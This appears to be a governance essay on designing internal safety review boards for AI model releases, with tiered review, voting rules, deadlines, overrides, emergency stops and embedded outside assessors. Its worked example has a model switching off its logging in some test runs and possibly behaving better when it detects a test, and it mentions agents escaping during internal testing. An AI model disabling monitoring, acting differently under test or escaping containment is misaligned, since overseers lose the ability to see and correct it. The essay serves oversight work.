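Microsoft's test in India, GPT-4 Turbo and Axon's Taser drones all led to disputes about whether a board should have reviewed the company's plan first. A company can settle such questions when it sets up its board. Schuett and colleagues sort the choices into five groups: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making and resources. They don't recommend a single design because most choices depend on the company. Their evidence comes from a handful of boards and from reasoning about incentives.

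To make the choices easier to compare, this section uses an invented company that makes 24 release decisions a year, including releases to its own staff. Its five-member board has three employees and two outsiders.

### Which releases need review

Of the 24 releases, 18 are routine, such as rewording a model's standing instructions, and take a reviewer 4 hours each. Five are substantial, such as a new model or a tool that lets an existing model send email, and take 40 hours each. One is a model at a danger threshold, meaning it might help someone kill many people or break into important computer systems, and takes 160 hours. A reviewer who takes part in every review spends 18 × 4 + 5 × 40 + 160 = 432 hours a year on them, about a quarter of a full-time job. Giving all 24 releases the fullest review would take each reviewer 3,840 hours, or more than two full-time jobs.

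If the company gave every release equal review time without increasing the total, each would get 18 hours, about a ninth of what the most dangerous model needs. The surveys of change approval boards also support lighter review for changes that a company can quickly undo, though they provide little evidence about rare disasters. The GPT-4o update was easy to undo, but it still gave people bad advice for several days. A release should therefore count as routine only if the company can reverse it and it is unlikely to do much harm before anybody notices.

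The product team knows each release best, so it could propose the tier. A reviewer would then confirm it, because the team saves weeks by classifying a substantial release as routine. Any reviewer could move a release up a tier, but moving one down would take a majority of the board.

Internal auditors who answer to the directors could re-examine a random sample of routine releases. If 2 of the 18 were in the wrong tier, a sample of three would have a 31% chance of including at least one. Over three years, the chance rises to about two thirds. The safeguard is modest, but product teams would not know which releases the auditors would pick.

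The board can also break a large decision into smaller ones. Schuett and colleagues describe staged release, in which a company releases a smaller model first, and larger ones only if it sees no meaningful misuse. OpenAI did this with its early model GPT-2. However, the board can learn little from a small model's record about an ability that only the large one has.

### Who decides, and who chooses the reviewers

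The board could decide by vote, an executive could decide after hearing the board, or the decision could require both to agree. The laboratory experiments favour groups over individuals, while the main argument for one decider is that everybody knows who is responsible. But none of the experiments compared a voting board with an executive who had heard its advice, so the evidence doesn't settle the choice.

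The number of decisions and the possible harm are a better guide to choosing between a committee and a single sign-off. A single executive can make the five substantial decisions more quickly, but for the one dangerous model it is worth requiring several people to agree.

That executive could be a chief risk officer, who oversees risk across the company. Schuett and colleagues suggest the role as a single point of accountability, which makes it easier for directors to act on a warning. Stelling and colleagues argue that independent oversight of this kind helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety in other high-risk industries. There is almost no evidence from AI developers because few have such an officer. The role works only if the officer has no launch targets and the directors set the officer's pay. An officer who is blamed for accidents but loses nothing from delays may be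 too cautious, which is a reason to let the chief executive overrule the officer on all but the most dangerous releases.

If the chief executive appoints the reviewers, he can choose people who understand the work, but he can also choose people who will agree with him. Schuett and colleagues consider the first appointments especially important because bad ones can threaten the whole board. They suggest a formation committee with enough time and expertise to find good candidates, and they think the board is more independent if it later chooses new members itself. But a board that picks its successors could become as unaccountable as the circles of friends that Freeman described. If the directors appointed members from a list that the review board draws up, neither side would have full control.

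Short terms weaken a board because its members can be replaced quickly. OpenAI's advisers serve for one year, so the company's leadership could replace all of them within a year. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, serve three-year terms, renewable twice. On a five-member board with staggered three-year terms, at most two seats normally fall vacant each year, so anyone who wanted to appoint four agreeable members would have to wait until the second year.

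Schuett and colleagues would allow a board member to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the board's code of conduct, and never for the member's position on a decision. Members who are employees also need protection in their jobs, since a company could leave a reviewer on the board and cut her bonus. The directors could require their own approval before anyone dismisses or demotes an employee member during her term or in the year after it. These arguments are plausible, but nobody seems to have compared the decisions of boards with different appointment and removal rules.

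### Separate judgements and the vote

Before the board meets, each member could write down what they found, which facts the others may have missed, and how likely they think serious harm is. The hidden-profile experiments are strong evidence that groups need help bringing out what only one member knows.

Writing things down might not solve the problem. Dutch board members who had a discussion procedure did no better than those without one. People who have committed to a view may also defend it instead of reconsidering. The company can reduce that risk by asking for facts and estimates before the meeting and for a yes or no only afterwards. An hour of writing adds little to a 40-hour review. If the company keeps the notes, an auditor can later check whether members mentioned facts that only one of them knew.

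The members' votes are advisory for substantial releases, but for the model at the danger threshold, the company could require a majority, unanimity or something in between. Under the error rates assumed in the mathematical models, requiring four approvals out of five would make both wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections rarer than they are with a single reviewer. Much of that advantage disappears if all five members have read the same summary.

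Schuett and colleagues say that members with a conflict of interest must abstain. But if release needs a fixed number of approvals, such as four from five seats, abstaining or missing the vote through illness has the same effect as voting no. The company therefore needs trained substitutes, including at least one outsider.

### Deadlines and what happens when they pass

Schuett and colleagues warn that a company could give its board information late or hide what matters in long documents. If a release goes ahead whenever the review deadline passes, the product team benefits from these tactics. If the release instead waits for the board's decision, reviewers can block it by doing nothing, without giving a reason. The company could also pass the decision to a named person, who must then decide on the available evidence. No experiment seems to have compared these defaults, so the case for each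 depends on who gains from delay and how much harm a mistake could do.

If the board does not respond, a routine release can go ahead, because the company can reverse it. The decision on a substantial release can pass to the chief risk officer. The company should hold a model at the danger threshold until the board responds, because an unresolved question about such a model may involve a risk of many deaths.

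The review period should begin only when the file is complete. Reviewers could have two days to name anything missing, after which they could no longer delay the start. In the upper two tiers, the file should include a safety case.

A reviewer who wants more time should have to name the test she wants and write down beforehand which result would change her mind. This makes it harder to ask for one test after another. A strict limit on the extra time, however, can rule out the most useful tests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b for download, METR (2025) reviewed the company's tests of whether someone could retrain the model for harm. METR did not assess whether releasing the model was a good idea, and OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. A laboratory study of biological risks could easily take longer than that, so the limit should be looser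 for the most dangerous models.

### Dissent, overrides and emergency stops

Many directors work part-time and rely on what managers tell them. Schuett and colleagues therefore recommend that a safety review board report directly to the directors, ideally to a risk committee. The Challenger investigation is firm evidence that an objection passed up through a chain of managers can fail to reach senior officials. It is less certain that those officials would have acted on the objection.

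Each member who disagrees with a decision in the upper two tiers could send the directors one page that no manager may edit. Even if all five members objected to all six releases, the directors would receive only 30 pages a year. Their response would depend partly on their duties. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says the terms of OpenAI's restructuring require the new corporation's directors to consider only its mission when deciding on safety and security. Directors who could also consider lost sales might respond differently to the same objection.

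Employees who aren't members, such as the tester, need a way to reach the board too. Schuett and colleagues suggest that it could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers, since it can pass a warning to the directors without making sensitive information public. They caution that the role is delicate and could easily make things worse. The role requires a member with relevant experience and employees who trust the board to protect them.

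Whoever overrides the board or the chief risk officer should write down the reasons before the release, answer the strongest objection, and state what evidence would show the decision to be wrong. NASA's decision to fly STS-121 over two recorded objections shows that this is workable even under a deadline. The experiments on accountability also support telling people in advance that they will have to explain their decisions. Lawyers might still draft the reasons, and readers might learn little from them.

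For the most dangerous model, only the directors should be able to override the review board. A fixed two-thirds vote of the directors would be clearer than requiring the same majority of them as of the review board, an option that Schuett and colleagues mention. Two of the review board's five members can block a release, and two out of five is not a majority for the directors to match.

An emergency stop has to work without a meeting. Meta's Oversight Board must normally give two days' notice even for a remote meeting, with an exception for imminent emergencies. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board could not respond properly to an emergency if it can meet only at the company's request. In OpenAI's incident of 20 September, the stop took a long time even though staff were already looking at the alert.

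The company could give one duty officer at a time the authority to stop any system alone, and promise not to punish stops made in good faith. Restarting would need approval from the chief risk officer and a board member, who would meet within a day. This makes stopping easier than restarting, which is sensible when a stop does little harm. Shutting down a model that hospitals rely on could do great harm, so the officer also needs to be able to restore the previous version. Nobody can shut down or roll back copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

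### The rules for each tier

The table summarizes these choices. The deadlines are judgements, not study results. They leave reviewers time for other work, since 40 hours is a third of 15 working days and 160 hours is half of 40 working days.

| | Routine | Substantial | At a danger threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a year | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| Who decides | Product lead, after one reviewer's check | Chief risk officer, after the board's advice | Chief executive, but only if four of the five members approve |
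| Deadline | 2 working days | 15 working days, with one extension of up to 10 | 40 working days; the directors must approve any extension after the first |
| If the deadline passes | The release goes ahead | The chief risk officer decides within 2 days | The release waits |
| Who may override | Any reviewer can move the release up a tier | Chief executive, with written reasons to the directors | Directors only, by two thirds and with written reasons |

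The three employees share the routine checks, so each spends 24 hours a year on them and 384 hours in total. The outsiders don't do these checks, so each spends 360 hours a year, an average of about seven a week.

### A contested release

Suppose the product team files a new code-writing model as substantial, and a reviewer agrees. The review ends on day 15, when the launch is due. On day 10 the tester reports the logging failures in 3 of 40 runs and asks for two more weeks.

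The board starts with the safety case. Stelling and colleagues explain that safety cases for advanced AI typically rely on one or more of three arguments: that the model cannot do serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could do it, or that the model is unlikely to try. The tester's finding weakens the argument about safeguards, because the company's monitoring depends on the logs. It also casts some doubt on the argument that the model is unlikely to try, but it does not affect the argument about ability. If the product team's case relies mainly on safeguards, it has a serious gap.

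The five members write their notes before they meet, and four of them think the set-up is probably to blame. One has noticed that all three failures came in the longest tasks. Another has read in the launch plan that customers will mostly use the model for long tasks. Neither knew the other's fact, but together the two facts suggest that customers might see the behaviour more often than the testers did.

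The board invites the tester to its meeting, and she proposes to repair the set-up and run the model again. If the fault lies in the model and the model still fails in 7.5% of runs, there is only a 4% chance that 40 new runs would show no failures. With 100 runs, the chance is below 0.1%. These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the model doesn't behave better when it detects a test. The repair will take most of the ten working days. She writes down that she will support the launch if all 100 runs are clean.

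The members vote three to two for the extension, and the chief risk officer grants it. The product lead appeals to the chief executive, who decides to wait. He could launch on day 15, but only after explaining to the directors why he would not wait ten days for a test that might settle the question.

If the runs are clean, the company launches two weeks late. If the model switches off its logging in 8 runs out of 100, the argument about safeguards fails, and a reviewer can move the model to the top tier, where it needs four approvals. A single failure would be harder to judge. There are no further extensions, so the chief risk officer has to decide, and might release the model for short tasks only.

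### Evidence from outside the company

The tester in this example and the people who built her test set-up work for the company. Outside assessors can find mistakes that all of them have missed, but only if the company gives the assessors enough access.

Until recently, outside evaluators saw little. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited records of the models' reasoning. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. In a narrower exercise that June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about it.

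Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need the same access as employees and that testing the finished model comes too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company's own staff use a model, long before its release. Safety also depends heavily on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use, which outsiders cannot assess from the model alone. Apollo sells this kind of work, or hopes to do more of it, but the Hugging Face incident supports its point because the agents escaped during testing inside OpenAI.

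OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 let outsiders work inside the company. Each of the four organisations has its own question to answer:

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs OpenAI's involvement to talk in substance with staff not on an approved list |
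| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains the terms of a shorter project in more detail. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to study a handful of models, selected tests, many records of earlier runs and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI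 refused. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the published report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, and Transluce can take complaints directly to that committee. A review board could usefully copy this arrangement, because the people with the power to stop a release would learn more than the public.

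Critics compare the agreements with Altman's promise of employee-like access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. She thinks these conversations matter because employees tell outsiders what the outsiders have missed. Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, argues that embedded auditing will fail if OpenAI hires the auditors for specific jobs. An assessor with a narrow task may have no right to follow an unexpected lead.

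OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce agrees that its access is not like an employee's, and it plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. The two sides mostly agree about what access the assessors have, but they disagree about whether OpenAI is working toward its promise or abandoning it. The second round of agreements will be better evidence of that than either side's statements.

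Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to OpenAI's control over staff and access and the different terms for each assessor. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) It also reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face incident had only six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than their own. Full access would not have solved that problem without more time.

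thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. A company's internal auditors can do that, but they are employees. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, an organisation concerned with auditing AI companies. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it has defined four levels of assurance for such audits. A review board could demand a higher level for a model at a danger threshold than for the others.

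Timing matters as much as access. The invented company's fullest review takes eight weeks. A six-week assessment like Transluce's would fit, but a four-month one like Apollo's would not. Outsiders would have to start while the model is still in training and give the board their findings before its members write their notes.

### Three objections

This design limits the deadlock that some executives will expect from a veto. The board has a veto over only one release a year, and no member can use it alone. Under the error rates assumed earlier, requiring four of the five members to approve a release would wrongly hold back a safe model about once in twelve years. Real reviewers may be more nervous and block safe models more often. If two members block every dangerous model, the directors can override them but must sign their own names to the decision. Deadlock is more harmful when the company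 wants to withdraw a model, so the duty officer can act alone, and the board's approvals should expire unless it renews them.

Others will object that executives ignore advice from a board that has no veto. Axon's drone announcement supports this objection. The FDA's usual agreement with its committees suggests otherwise, though the agency and the committees may simply be responding to the same evidence. In the hypothetical company, the directors would see every override. If the chief executive overrode the chief risk officer on three of five substantial releases in a year, the directors could extend the review board's veto to substantial releases.

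The board also can't advise on releases that nobody brings to it. An internal auditor could check for these by comparing a list of the company's releases with a list of the board's reviews, which would take an afternoon for 24 releases. This check would have caught a release that skipped review because someone misreported what the lawyers had said. It might not catch a test run by a partner company, unless the contract gives the auditor access to the partner's records.

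The hardest objection to answer is that members paid by the company are not independent. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that employees on an internal board find it harder to play an adversarial role and have less protection if they argue for something unpopular. Rules on pay and dismissal help, but an employee who hopes to be promoted still has a reason to be agreeable. An outside board would be more independent and could hold the company to a contract. But it would take longer to get information, and Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept one.

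A board that includes both employees and outsiders gets part of the benefit of outside review. If it has three employees and two outsiders, and a release needs four approvals, the two outsiders can block the release together. The company pays the outsiders too, so it matters how the payment is arranged. Meta pays for its Oversight Board through a trust that it funds several years in advance, which makes it harder for Meta to punish the board for a single decision. The Oversight Board's budget is $20 million a year, but two part-time reviewers would need only a small fraction of that.

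A company that wanted more independence could give outsiders three of the board's five seats, so that a dangerous model would need votes from at least two of them to be approved. The board would then have only two members who know from daily work how the company tests its models and whom to ask when a result looks odd.
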